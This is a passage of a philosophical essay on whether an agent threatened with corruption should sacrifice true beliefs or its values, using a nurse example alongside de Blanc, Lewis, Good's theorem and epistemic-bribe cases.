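*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum theory, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. Its new model of the world is more accurate, but the agent can't identify its goal in that model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis because the agent's ontology, the set of things its model contains, has changed.

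The evidence supports the new theory, so by the definition used so far, nothing has corrupted this agent's beliefs. But the agent could keep its goal as written only if it kept believing the old theory, so an agent determined never to change its values would have a reason to avoid learning physics.

De Blanc would rather translate the goal. In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four locations, then discovers that there are five. De Blanc's method matches the new locations to the old ones so that the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible, both about where a step left or right will lead and about what the agent will see. In the best of ten runs, a computer search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

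The search matched the middle location about equally to the two inner locations of the old corridor. This doesn't affect an agent that wants to be at the end. But if the agent's goal had been to stand one step from the left-hand end, the same translation would give a utility of 1 to the second location and about 0.5 to the third. The agent would have acquired a mild interest in the middle of the corridor just by learning how long it was. It is hard to say whether the agent would have rejected this change beforehand, since it didn't know the middle location existed.

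De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations would avoid translation, because observations stay the same kind of thing whatever theory the agent adopts. But de Blanc wants agents to care about the world itself, as Hibbard does with model-based utility functions.

The crisis shows that some changes in belief also change values, but the nurse's first drug doesn't cause that kind of change. It gives her a false belief about which medicine works better, but her picture of the world still includes patients and recovery. A drug that convinced her that sick people feel nothing and are only pretending would be much closer to de Blanc's case. She would still want to relieve suffering, but she would see none in the clinic, and her patients might not be able to tell her from a nurse who had stopped caring.

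### Values under full information

Informed-desire views connect values to beliefs in another way, by holding that a person's real values are what she would want if she were fully informed. David Lewis explored a related kind of theory in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), a symposium with Michael Smith and Mark Johnston. Dispositional theories explain what is valuable by what people would be disposed to value under suitable conditions.

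If an informed-desire view is right, the nurse's first drug cannot change her real values, because full information would correct her mistake about the medicines. It can, however, stop her from serving those values. The second drug is harder to classify. A nurse who has taken it might care about her patients again if she knew everything about their lives and illnesses. If so, she still has her real values, but her current desires no longer reflect them. If she still wouldn't care, the drug has changed how she responds to information, which is separate from the information itself. An informed-desire view therefore still distinguishes beliefs from values, but draws the line in a different place.

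Full information might also do damage. A nurse who took in every detail of every death in the world might go numb, but few people would say that she had really felt numb about her patients all along. To exclude such cases, defenders of the view have to say which responses to the truth count as learning and which count as injury. The same difficulty makes corruption of values so hard to define.

### Desires as beliefs about what is good

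There would be no distinction between damaged beliefs and damaged values if wanting something were the same as believing it to be good. The second drug would then have to work by convincing the nurse that commission is good and recovery is not, so it would cause a false belief, as the first drug does.

Lewis attacked a precise version of this idea in *Desire as belief* (1988) and again in 1996, namely the thesis that a rational agent desires something exactly as strongly as she believes it is good. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) reconstructs his simplest argument, which goes as follows for a nurse considering a plan to open the clinic on Sundays.

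1. If the thesis is true, the strength of her desire for Sunday opening equals her credence that Sunday opening is good.
2. Learning that the clinic will open on Sundays would not change how desirable she finds it.
3. So learning this would not change her credence that Sunday opening is good either.
4. But perfectly ordinary evidence can put her in a position where it would.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose she has a credence of 0.5 that the clinic will open on Sundays and a credence of 0.5 that Sunday opening is good, and she treats the two claims as independent. Each of the four combinations then has a credence of 0.25. A colleague she trusts tells her that at least one of the claims is true, which eliminates one combination and leaves the other three with a credence of 1/3 each. Her credence that Sunday opening is good is now 2/3, but it would fall to 1/2 if she learned that the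 clinic will open, which contradicts the third step. She has followed conditionalization throughout, so Lewis concluded that the thesis must be wrong.

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* rejects the second step. Lewis used Jeffrey's theory, in which the desirability of something is usually understood as how welcome the news of it would be. As the nurse becomes more certain that the clinic will open on Sundays, hearing that it will is less of a surprise to her. Once she is certain, hearing it is no more welcome than hearing that the clinic will either open or not. So learning that something is true generally changes how desirable it is in this sense.

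The original thesis fails, because the same paper gives a separate counterexample to any version with only two levels of goodness. Broome's proposal in *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991) survives. He proposes that a rational person desires things as strongly as she expects them to be good, where her expectation is an average over many possible degrees of goodness, weighted by her credences. According to the 2015 paper, this is consistent with decision theory as long as the content of claims about goodness is not fixed.

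Even if Broome is right, beliefs and desires are still distinct attitudes, which a rational person keeps consistent. After the second drug, the nurse might still believe that recovery is much better than the commission and want the commission anyway. Broome's thesis implies that she would be irrational, but it doesn't imply that the drug is impossible.

### Preferences as expectations that never change

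Active inference, a theory of how living things perceive and act, comes closer to merging beliefs and preferences because it represents both as expectations. An agent tries to make its observations fit its expectations, either by revising the expectations or by changing the world. For example, a woman who expects to be warm but feels cold puts on a coat, because her preference for warmth is an expectation that she acts on and never revises.

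*Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, explains why such expectations have to stay fixed. If they changed with experience, agents would gradually start to prefer whatever was likely, even if it would kill them. For example, a traveller lost in the snow would come to expect cold and stop looking for shelter.

The theory therefore keeps a version of the division, between expectations that evidence can change and expectations that it cannot, but a belief can fall on the same side as values. The first drug left the nurse so certain of the worse medicine that she came to distrust the journal, and no evidence can revise her expectation that patients on this medicine will do well. If she behaved as active inference describes, she would try to make that expectation come true, perhaps by giving the medicine to people who were about to get better anyway.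 Her false belief would work like a preference for seeing the medicine succeed.

The post argues that active inference leaves out people's uncertainty about their own preferences. For example, Alice wants to be successful but can only go by how successful she feels. A rejection from a prestigious university would make her feel like a failure, so she plans to apply to a worse one that is sure to take her. But she also wants a friend to think well of her, and guilt about how the easy choice would look may push her to apply to the better university. In the post's model, Alice has two sets of fixed expectations and acts sometimes on one and sometimes on the other. This inconsistency helps her by stopping her from giving up actual success in order to feel successful. The author offers this as a hypothesis and admits that they don't know the active inference literature well.

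A reader of the post objects that only the deepest expectations, such as those about body temperature, are fixed. In layered versions of the theory, expectations nearer the senses change quickly and resemble beliefs, while deeper ones change slowly and resemble preferences. Beliefs and values would then differ only in degree. The nurse would have to ask how deep a layer each drug affects and how long its effects would take to wear off. Those questions make sense even if nobody can say exactly where beliefs end and values begin.

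### Telling them apart over time

The best reply to the formal argument is that different combinations of beliefs and values may lead to the same choice now but respond differently to new evidence. The two nurses in the last rows of the table both prescribe syrup, one because she has a false belief about how common the strains are and the other because her values have changed. Laboratory results should eventually lead them to prescribe differently.

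No test of this patient would distinguish the misinformed nurse from the nurse with changed values. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of patients with the first strain and 30% of those with the second. After a positive result, the misinformed nurse's credence in the first strain rises from 0.2 to about 0.43, which makes tablets worth 1.71 to her and syrup 1.14. The other nurse's credence rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which makes tablets worth 1.2 to her and syrup 0.8. Both switch to tablets, and both value them 1.5 times as much as syrup. Whatever the test result, conditionalization multiplies both nurses' odds on the first strain by the same factor, so the difference in their credences still offsets the difference in their utilities.

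Results from a series of patients do separate them. Suppose the two strains are in fact equally common, and the misinformed nurse holds her belief about as firmly as if she had already seen ten patients, two of them with the first strain. Laboratory reports on her next ten patients show five cases of each. Her credence that a new patient has the first strain is now

(2 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 0.35

Tablets are worth 1.4 to her and syrup 1.3, so she goes back to tablets. The other nurse expected equal numbers all along. Syrup is still worth twice as much to her as tablets, and she keeps prescribing it.

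A sceptic can still avoid this conclusion by claiming that the misinformed nurse was never wrong about the strains, but cared far more about what happens in worlds where the first strain is rare. She would return to tablets on this account too, as the reports made such worlds less likely, so no record of her prescriptions could refute it. But caring about patients in this way would be very strange. People normally assume that someone's values apply to different patients in much the same way. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and it seems safe to make about nurses.

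Evidence beyond prescriptions also helps, and the simplest way to get it is to ask the nurse how common she thinks the strains are. Baccelli notes that some decision theorists accept such reports as evidence and that Robert Nau thinks nothing else can reveal an agent's true probabilities. The economist Jacques Drèze found a way to use choices alone if the agent can influence which state occurs. Suppose the original nurse could run a hygiene campaign after which 90% of cases would be of the first strain. The recipe that turned her credences of 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.2 and 0.8 multiplied them by 0.4 and 1.6. Applied to 0.9 and 0.1, the same multipliers give 0.36 and 0.16. These add up to 0.52 rather than 1, so they can't be credences, and the rival account of her fails.

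Drèze's method works only under strong assumptions, for instance that the agent's utilities do not also depend on the chosen act. Baccelli shows that, under similar assumptions, choices can reveal the beliefs of some agents that cannot influence the state. One example is a cautious agent that holds several sets of credences and judges each option by whichever set makes it look worst. The problem remains for an agent that maximises expected utility and cannot influence the state.

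An engineer may be able to inspect an artificial agent's internal workings. The agents in Everitt and colleagues' model have a belief ρ and a utility function u as separate parts, so a designer could change one and check that the other had stayed the same. A system that acquired its beliefs and values through training may not have separate parts for them, and a change in its training may alter both.

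So the nurse's question still makes sense. She knows what the drugs do and can predict how she would respond to laboratory reports after taking each of them. This helps less with finding a general rule, such as "always protect your values" or "always protect your beliefs." To follow either rule, an agent must know which kind of damage it faces, and a drug that makes patients' suffering invisible is hard to classify as damage to beliefs or to values.

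An agent that compares losses can mostly do without the labels "belief" and "value". Redescribing the nurse's present credences and utilities by the recipe would leave every product of credence and utility unchanged, and therefore both of her losses. She needs the labels only if she minds being wrong for its own sake, because she then has to know which part of her mind is the belief before she can count its falsehood as a loss.

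## Whether practical reasons can justify a false belief or ignored evidence

An agent that cares about not being wrong, apart from the consequences, has a reason to avoid false beliefs even when they do no other harm. Evidentialists hold that only evidence can be a reason for belief, so in their view the cures the nurse could save by taking the first drug give her no reason to believe what it would make her believe. Pragmatists think the cures may give her such a reason. Anyone who thinks she should protect her values by accepting a false belief seems to need the pragmatists to be right.

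### Evidence as the only reason to believe

The mathematician W. K. Clifford gave evidentialism its best-known form in 1876, in an essay for the Metaphysical Society. He claimed that it is always wrong for anyone to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, calls this a moralized version of evidentialism. Clifford thought that such beliefs violate a duty to other people, and he compared them to a pestilence that spreads from one person through the town. The nurse's false belief would spread this way if she wrote it into the guideline her three colleagues follow.

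Evidentialists need not appeal to morality. Pasnau (2018), in *Belief in a Fallen World*, describes a simple version of their view on which people should believe a claim when, and only when, they have sufficient evidence that it is true. He doubts that anyone could accept this without qualification, because we can all imagine the fate of the planet depending on someone believing a convenient falsehood. Evidentialists tend to dismiss such cases as marginal, but Pasnau thinks that less dramatic ones occur all the time. He is writing about full belief, meaning commitment to the truth of a claim. He suspects that something closer to evidentialism holds for credences, which the nurse uses in her calculations.

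A pragmatist might reply that evidence matters only because it is useful, so people who want true beliefs should follow it, just as people who want to be fit should exercise. Thomas Kelly criticised this idea in 2003, and Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, notes that Kelly's argument depends on denying that people always have the goal of believing what is true. Suppose the nurse is halfway through a detective novel when a colleague accidentally reveals who the murderer is. She did not want to know, but she now has as much reason to believe it as anyone else would. So evidence seems to bear on what she should believe whether or not she wants the truth.

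### Pascal's wager and James's reply

Pascal's wager is the most famous argument for believing something because of what the believer stands to gain. William James, in *The Will to Believe*, retells it roughly as follows. Reason cannot settle whether God exists, but everyone has to bet one way or the other. People who bet on God gain eternal happiness if they are right and lose little if they are wrong. If someone's credence in God is p and the reward is infinite, the expected utility of believing is p × ∞, which is infinite for any p above zero.

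James is not impressed by this reasoning. He remarks that if we were God, we would probably enjoy denying the reward to people who believed because of such a calculation. He adds that a self-proclaimed prophet could offer the same infinite reward for believing in him, but the offer would not move anyone who found his claim incredible.

James's own defence of belief without sufficient evidence is narrower, and applies only to a choice between two claims that he calls a genuine option. Both claims must seem possible to the person, she must be unable to avoid choosing, and the choice must be important and hard to repeat or reverse. James argues that if evidence by its nature cannot settle such a choice, feeling may and must decide it. He adds that leaving the question open is itself a decision made on feeling, with the same risk of missing the truth. According to notes on the Princeton University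 website, also titled *The Will to Believe*, James does not appeal directly to future happiness as Pascal does.

James would not permit the nurse to believe that the worse of two medicines is more effective, because trials can show which one is.

James also discussed beliefs that help to make themselves true. *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* has the example of a student whose yoga teacher is never wrong. The teacher tells her that her chance of managing a handstand will equal her credence that she will manage it. Her credence is 0.5, and in this example conditionalization would leave it there. Now suppose she scores her credence by the square of its distance from the truth, where 1 stands for success and 0 for failure, so that a lower score is better. With a credence of 0.5 she is bound to score 0.25. With a credence of 1 she would certainly succeed and would score a perfect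 0. (So would a credence of 0, though she would then fall over.)

If rational belief aims at accuracy, the student should jump to one of the extremes, and conditionalization is not always rational. Anyone who holds that it is always rational therefore cannot justify it by the aim of accuracy. The paper favors keeping conditionalization, but acknowledges that its defenders then need another explanation of why anyone should follow it. The nurse's case is easier because believing in medicine B will not make it better.

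A belief may also be pleasant to hold. *In Defence of False Beliefs*, a forum essay, separates a belief's decision value, which is how much better or worse a person's choices turn out because of it, from its intrinsic value, which is what she gains just by having it. In its example, Gina believes that a benevolent being called Galactus watches over her, and Lucius has no such belief. They work equally hard and make almost the same decisions, but Gina wakes up cheerful every day and Lucius doesn't, so the essay concludes that Gina has the better life.

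Readers replied that a miserable Gina and a cheerful Lucius would be just as easy to invent. One also objected to the essay's example of a teenager who is overjoyed to think that someone loves him. The essay gives this belief hardly any decision value, but if it is false, he may well act on it and drive the other person away. This is a good reason to doubt claims that a belief does nothing but provide comfort.

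### A reason to believe and a reason to cause a belief

Suppose a supplier offers the clinic a year of free vaccines if the nurse comes to believe that medicine B is better than medicine A, and can check with a scanner whether she does. The vaccines are not evidence about medicine B, so the offer gives her a reason to cause the belief but no reason to believe that B is better. She would be making an obvious mistake if she reasoned, "We need vaccines, so B must be better." But there would be nothing wrong with reasoning, "We need vaccines, so I will take a drug that makes me believe B is better."

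Once we distinguish these two reasons, evidentialists and pragmatists can agree about most cases. When the kidnapped man convinces himself that he is saving a puppy, the evidentialist is right that nothing supports his belief, since he is tied to a chair, but the pragmatist is also right that preparing himself to believe it may be the most sensible thing he can do. Similarly, the nurse who takes the first drug may act rationally tonight and hold an unjustified belief tomorrow. Those who think she should protect her values need only claim that taking the drug tonight is rational, which evidentialism about belief does not rule out.

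Clifford's version does rule it out, because he thought acquiring such a belief wrongs other people. But the nurse can include that harm when she compares her losses, as she did with the harm to patients whose nurses follow her guideline. If the first drug leads to less harm to others than the second, concern for others favours the first.

Some pragmatists may reject the distinction between a reason to believe something and a reason to get oneself to believe it. They could say that a reason to get myself to exercise is a reason to exercise, and that belief is no different. One answer is that people can exercise to win a prize but usually cannot believe something to win one. James himself says that no effort of will could make us believe that Abraham Lincoln never existed, or that two one-dollar bills add up to a hundred dollars. This answer depends on a limit of human minds, and an agent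 that could edit its own beliefs might not have that limit. But editing in a belief would not make it better supported. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call the prize a reason for the belief or a reason for the edit, and the nurse can choose her drug without settling it.

### Buying many truths with one falsehood

Someone who cares only about the truth might still accept a false belief in exchange for many true ones. Philosophers call such offers epistemic bribes. Berker discusses Richard Fumerton's version of a case that Roderick Firth devised. A scientist has thought hard about whether God exists and concluded that he does not. She can get a grant only from a religious organisation that funds believers, and she is too bad a liar to pretend. The question is whether she should believe in God, given that the grant would let her learn a great many important truths and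 discard many errors.

Berker answers that the scientist's belief in God would not be epistemically rational, however many truths it led her to. Critics often complain that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons by letting one person suffer whenever others gain more. Similarly, Berker argues, anyone who thinks the scientist's belief is justified ignores the "separateness of propositions". The truth of her later beliefs about physics or biology has no bearing on whether she is justified in believing in God.

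Berker argues against the popular view that what people should believe depends on how well their beliefs promote truth. Its defenders can try to avoid the scientist's case by counting only the truths she believes now, not those she would learn later. Berker replies with a paradox made of three equally plausible claims, exactly one of which is false. A student gives up trying to find the false one and goes back to believing all three. He then holds two true beliefs and one false one, which looks like a net gain, but he should suspend judgement. If a falsehood counts for more than twice as much as a truth, a paradox with more claims would make the same point.

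Other defenders judge a belief by the reliability of the method that produced it. Berker imagines someone who, whenever he considers a whole number, concludes that it is not prime. He is right 75% of the time for numbers up to 100 and about 92% of the time for numbers up to a million. His success rate approaches 100% as the range grows, but his belief that 7 is not prime is still unjustified.

These cases count strongly against the view that a belief can be justified by the true beliefs it leads to. They do not show that the scientist would be wrong to take a pill that made her believe in God, because taking a pill is an act rather than a belief. But they do limit what the nurse can achieve by giving inaccuracy a negative value. If a drug gave her one false belief about medicines and a hundred true ones, the true beliefs might be a good reason to take it, but they would not support the false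 one.

Some trades seem acceptable even by the standards of good belief. *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes*, a post on Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, compares two examples. In the first, which David Christensen proposed in 2000, he meets a fish expert at a party. He is carrying a device that finds a point on which they disagree and replaces his belief with the expert's. Christensen thought it reasonable to use the device, and the post tentatively supports this view.

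The other example comes from Hilary Greaves. Emily sees a child playing in front of her, and more children are waiting in a summerhouse. They can read her mind. If she becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, they will all come out. If she is certain that there is one, they have a 50% chance of coming out. Suppose there are ten of them, and score each of her credences by its squared distance from the truth, as for the handstand. If she believes her eyes, she has a perfect score for the child she sees and 0.25 for each of the others:

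0 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.5

If she denies what she sees, she is completely wrong about one child and right about ten:

1 + 10 × 0 = 1

If there are more than four children in the summerhouse, the false belief that no child is in front of her makes her more accurate overall. Yet most people think she should go on believing that there is a child in front of her.

Why is Christensen's trade acceptable if Emily's isn't? The post first clarifies that the device must change more than one belief. If Christensen thinks that emperor angelfish have green stripes, he probably also remembers the picture that taught him so, and replacing only the belief about the stripes would leave it inconsistent with the rest. The device therefore has to adjust many beliefs at once, and some of those it removes may be true, in which case Christensen also loses some truths to gain others.

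It also doesn't help that he doesn't know which beliefs will change. Suppose the device first displayed all the changes and let him cancel. If accepting the trade is reasonable without the display, accepting can hardly be unreasonable for every specific trade the display might show.

The post offers a better explanation, based on what happens afterwards. If Christensen is sure that the fish have blue stripes and remembers using the device, he can infer that the belief came from an expert. If Emily is sure that a drug is making her hallucinate a child and remembers pressing a button to cause this conviction, she has a reason to drop it. But either of them might forget, and the post finally suggests that the beliefs differ in importance. Many truths about fish may compensate for one mistake about fish, but truths about who will come out to play cannot compensate for a mistake about whether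 one's senses work.

The post suggests that Emily is still open to criticism if she presses a button instead of forming the belief directly, and it leans towards calling that irrational too. But this is a judgment about good inquiry. If pressing the button would save a life, it would be strange to refuse for the sake of having accurate beliefs.

The nurse's first drug is more like the fish example than the example of Emily's eyes, because it changes the nurse's opinion of one medicine and leaves her able to read a chart. A drug that convinced her that patients always lie about their symptoms would be more like Emily's case, because the nurse relies on what patients tell her for almost everything else she believes about them.

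### Making oneself irrational to defeat a robber

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man who has good reason to make himself irrational. A robber breaks into the man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens a safe full of gold. If the man opens it, the robber will probably kill the whole family so that nobody can identify his car. If the man refuses, the robber will probably kill one child to show that he is serious. The man therefore drinks a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. He says that he loves his children and therefore asks the robber to kill them. Threats and torture can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber's best option is to leave before the police arrive.

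The drug breaks the connection between what the man believes, what he wants and what he does. It need not give him a false belief about guns or make him stop loving his children. So an agent may be able to give up that connection instead of its beliefs or values, at least for fifteen minutes and with no weapon within reach.

It is rational for the man to drink the drug, although what he does under its influence isn't rational. Some philosophers have tried to avoid this split by calling an act rational whenever it comes from a disposition worth having. Parfit (2001) argues against them in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*. Suppose a woman makes herself into someone who ignores all threats, and people sensibly stop threatening her. Then a fool who hasn't heard about this threatens to set off a bomb unless she hands over a coconut. She did well to acquire the disposition, but it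 would be irrational to keep the coconut. Likewise, the first drug may be the better one for the nurse to take, but that doesn't make the prescriptions she writes after taking it good, and a colleague who notices them should object.

### Whether anyone can adopt a belief she knows to be false

The robber's victim had a drug to hand, but without one, a person who knows that a belief is false may be unable to adopt it, however much she would gain. Pasnau quotes Jonathan Adler, who thinks this is impossible in principle, because nobody can hold a belief while regarding her own reasons for it as inadequate. Pasnau agrees that it would be contradictory to believe something and also believe that it is unlikely to be true. But he thinks a person can believe something while recognising that all her information, taken together, would count against it, as long as she doesn't give weight to all of that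 evidence. He allows that this may be better called long-term acceptance than belief, and doesn't mind which term people use as long as the person acts and talks like a believer.

The indirect methods are more familiar. Pascal told doubters to go to mass and take holy water until belief came. Soares kept his useful false beliefs separate from the rest of his thinking. With either method, the person has to avoid thinking too often about why she started using it.

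Another difficulty, which readers of *In Defence of False Beliefs* raised, is that choosing the most useful bias requires an unbiased comparison of the options. Whoever makes the comparison knows the truth, at least at the time. One reader answered that the believer need not choose the bias, since natural selection may have favoured biases that helped people get on with their neighbours. That would explain how useful false beliefs are possible, but not how someone could acquire one on purpose.

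The nurse's drug gives her the belief but doesn't ensure that she keeps it. If she remembers taking the drug, she has the same reason to doubt the belief as Emily with her button. To work, the drug must also make her forget taking it, or make her so certain of the belief that the memory has no effect. Either effect further damages her beliefs, and she should count that damage when she compares the drugs.

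### Why free information is never worth less than nothing

Refusing to learn something is less extreme than adopting a false belief, and much easier. The nurse cannot simply decide to believe in medicine B, but she can decide not to open the envelope with the results of its trial. Can it ever be rational to refuse evidence in this way?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free information before it chooses. Leonard Savage had shown nearly the same result in 1954. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea to Hosiasson's work of 1931 and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

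Let Cr(s) be the agent's credence that the world is in state s, and let U(a, s) be the utility of act a in that state. The proof has four steps.

1. If the agent chooses now, act a is worth EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s), summed over all states. Let a* be the act for which this is highest.
2. If the agent first learns result e and follows conditionalization, act a is worth EU(a | e) = Σ Cr(s | e) × U(a, s).
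3. The agent's present credence in each state is the average of the credences it might have after learning, weighted by how likely each result is. So the present value of a* is also an average: EU(a*) = Σ Cr(e) × EU(a* | e), summed over all results.
4. After learning e, the agent will choose whichever act is then best. That act is worth at least EU(a* | e), because a* is still available. So the average value of learning first is at least EU(a*).

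The information has value if at least one possible result would lead the agent to a better act than a*. If none would, the agent still chooses a* and is no worse off.

Suppose the nurse has ten patients with a dangerous infection. An injection will cure all ten if the bacteria are of the ordinary kind and none if they are resistant, and she thinks the two equally likely. Capsules will cure six in either case. Without further information, the injection is worth 5 cures and the capsules 6, so she gives the capsules. If a laboratory first tells her which bacteria they are, she can give the injection when it works and the capsules when it doesn't:

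0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8

*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extended the result to evidence that leaves the agent uncertain, such as a blurred laboratory report.

The proof still needs several assumptions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion clearly false without them. Getting the information must have no drawbacks of its own, so the theorem doesn't cover the ending of the nurse's detective novel. Learning it must not change the facts that determine which act is best, as it might if a rival were watching to see whether the nurse looked. The agent must also conditionalize on the information and then choose the best act.

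Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the result also fails, on plausible decision theories, for agents whose beliefs or desires are imprecise. Take a cautious agent that holds a range of credences and judges each option by the least favourable one. Someone has tossed a fair coin, and the agent can have either a guaranteed 4 or a bet that pays 10 for heads. The bet is worth 5, so the agent would take it. A stranger then offers to reveal whether the coin matches the weather in a distant town, where heads matches rain and tails matches dry weather. The agent has no idea about that weather, so its credence in rain ranges from 0 to 1. Whether it hears that they match or that they don't, its credence in heads will then range from 0 to 1 too. The bet's lowest expected value is now 0, so the agent takes the 4, and it would have paid the stranger beforehand not to tell it.

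### When the information may change the agent's values

The most important assumption here is in step 4. The agent that chooses after learning must have the same utility function as the agent that decides whether to learn. Otherwise, the later choice could be worse than a* by present standards.

Suppose the only laboratory belongs to the supplier, and the nurse can collect the result only at one of its weekend conferences. Some nurses come home from these caring about nothing but commission. If she became one of them, she would give her ten patients something useless but profitable, and by her present values the outcome would be worth 0. Let q be her credence that this will happen. Going to the conference is then worth

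(1 − q) × 8 + q × 0

and staying at home is worth 6. She should stay at home if q is above 0.25. At q = 0.3, for example, the conference is worth only 5.6.

The threshold depends on how bad the changed values would be. If her later self would still cure c patients, she should refuse when

q > (8 − 6) / (8 − c)

The top of the fraction is what she would gain from the information, and the bottom is what she would lose if her values changed after she had it. If her later self would cure four, q has to be above 0.5, but if it would cure six or more, she should always go. The ignorant agent that Everitt and colleagues describe would overlook all this, because it expects its later self to keep choosing by its present values.

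She can often avoid the choice by getting the information without exposing herself to the influence. She could send a colleague who has no interest in conferences, or ask the laboratory to phone her with the result. If she would accept the result by phone, her objection is to the conference; otherwise, she is avoiding the result.

The sum also assumes that she can put numbers on what would happen to her. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can always do this. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way and changes what matters most to her. Having a first child may be like this, and so would becoming a vampire. Someone who has never been a vampire doesn't know what being one would be like for her, so Paul argues that she cannot assign it a utility or calculate whether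 to become one. She might instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

Paul's argument is a serious problem for someone deciding by how her own life will feel. It is less serious for the nurse, who is counting recoveries and can look up how patients fared after other nurses went to the conference. She may have only a rough estimate of q, but that is enough if one nurse in fifty came back changed. Someone who wants the change, like Bostrom's prospective parents, should not assign it a value of 0.

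### Closed minds

Refusing information has a bad name because people often do it to avoid finding out that they are wrong. A flawed argument, known as the dogmatism paradox, seems to excuse them. If the nurse knows that medicine A is better, then any evidence for medicine B must be misleading, so she should ignore it. The same reasoning would allow anyone who knows anything to ignore all evidence to the contrary. The argument wrongly assumes that she will still know that A is better after seeing the evidence. If her credence in A is 0.95 and a trial that is right 95% of the time favours B, her credence falls to 0.5. She then no longer knows that A is better, so her earlier knowledge did not justify treating the trial as misleading in advance.

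Pasnau describes a promising undergraduate who would not study philosophy because she was a Christian and did not want to risk her faith. An evidentialist would see this as a shocking betrayal of her epistemic duties. Pasnau thinks her choice might be defensible if believing in God has a value that does not depend on how likely God is to exist.

The third step of Good's proof gives her a way to examine her own reasons. A credence must equal the average of the credences that she expects to have after seeing the evidence. If hers is 0.9, she might expect a 20% chance that philosophy will lower it to 0.5 and an 80% chance that it will raise it to 1:

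0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9

She cannot consistently expect honest evidence to lower her credence on average. If she does expect philosophy to leave her with less faith on average, she probably either already has reason for a lower credence and would prefer not to notice, or expects something besides evidence to change her mind, such as wanting to fit in with clever friends who find religion embarrassing. In the second case, she has a respectable reason to be wary of joining the department but little reason to avoid the books.

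People sometimes defend ignoring evidence on the ground that a false belief prevents a worse error. For example, a nurse who is careless with arithmetic might wrongly believe that even a slight overdose of a certain painkiller is fatal, and check every dose twice out of fear. If she learned that only large overdoses are harmful, she might stop checking and eventually give one by misplacing a decimal point. Her values would be the same as before, but she would violate Good's assumption that the agent responds well to what it learns.

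The best remedy would be to correct both errors by giving the nurse the facts about the painkiller and a calculator. We can rarely be sure that two errors offset each other, and accurate beliefs are usually more useful than inaccurate ones, so anyone who wants to preserve an error should have specific evidence that it is doing good. The nurse would struggle to supply that evidence herself, because she would no longer hold the false belief once she understood why it was useful.

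### Protecting values and protecting prejudice

The threshold for q has the uncomfortable consequence of protecting bad values as well as good ones. Suppose a cruel man knows that reading his victims' letters would probably make him kind. By his present values that would be a disaster, and the letters would do little to improve his other decisions, so he should leave them unopened. The calculation correctly identifies what serves his values, but it doesn't depend on whether those values are worth protecting.

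A prison nurse might ask not to know what her patients have done. She thinks a murderer with pneumonia should get the same care as a thief with pneumonia, and she suspects that reading their files would make it harder for her to treat them equally. The files would not help her choose a treatment, so she would gain nothing from reading them. Any chance that they would make her care less and do her work worse is therefore a good enough reason not to look.

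Both of them refuse true information because it might change what they care about. But the cruel man would learn from the letters what his own acts do to people, which he ought to consider when he decides whether to go on, while the files have nothing to do with treating pneumonia. Refusal tends to protect values when the information is irrelevant to the choices those values govern, or when the change would come from how someone delivers it, as at the supplier's conference. It tends to protect prejudice when the information is relevant and the change would come from understanding it. A nurse who is fond of medicine B and won't open the envelope with the trial in it is protecting a prejudice, even if she sincerely calls it loyalty to what has always worked.

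The agent still has to judge what is relevant, and a cruel man will say that his victims' suffering is irrelevant. People who want to know whether they are refusing to consider something relevant would do better to ask someone who doesn't share the value at stake and has nothing to gain from changing it.

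## Whether false beliefs are easier to repair than changed values

In the two-drug example, the nurse's false belief led to 40 fewer cures because she gave medicine B to all 100 patients and learned nothing from how they fared. A nurse who still cared about recoveries would watch for them. The argument that false beliefs are easier to repair than changed values relies on her wanting to correct her mistake. But she might try and fail, and someone else might repair values that an agent would leave as they are.

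### What ten patients can teach the nurse

Suppose the nurse knows that one medicine cures 80% of patients and the other 40%, and that the first drug has left her with a credence of 0.9 that B is the better one. Her odds that B is the worse one are then 1 to 9. If she follows conditionalization, each patient she treats with B changes those odds. A recovery is half as likely if B is the worse medicine (0.4 against 0.8), so it halves them. A failure is three times as likely (0.6 against 0.2), so it triples them. If four of her first ten patients recover, the odds become

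1/9 × (1/2)⁴ × 3⁶ ≈ 5.1

She now thinks B is about five times as likely to be the worse medicine as the better one, so she switches to A. About 8 of 10 patients would have recovered on A, so her mistake has prevented about 4 recoveries instead of 40.

She might be unlucky and see five of the ten recover, in which case B would still look slightly better to her and she would carry on. Four or fewer recoveries would change her mind, and the chance of that is about 63%. After twenty patients, eleven or fewer would be enough, and the chance of that is about 94%.

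The nurse who took the second drug would see the same results and go on prescribing B for the commission.

### When the predictions of learners converge

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this kind of correction is very general. Imagine a learner that follows conditionalization and observes an endless series of events. Let P be the true probabilities and Q the learner's credences. Suppose that every event with a probability above zero under P also has one above zero under Q. Then, with probability 1, the largest difference between the two sets of predictions about the rest of the series shrinks towards zero as the number of observations, n, grows:

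max over E of |P(E | first n observations) − Q(E | first n observations)| → 0

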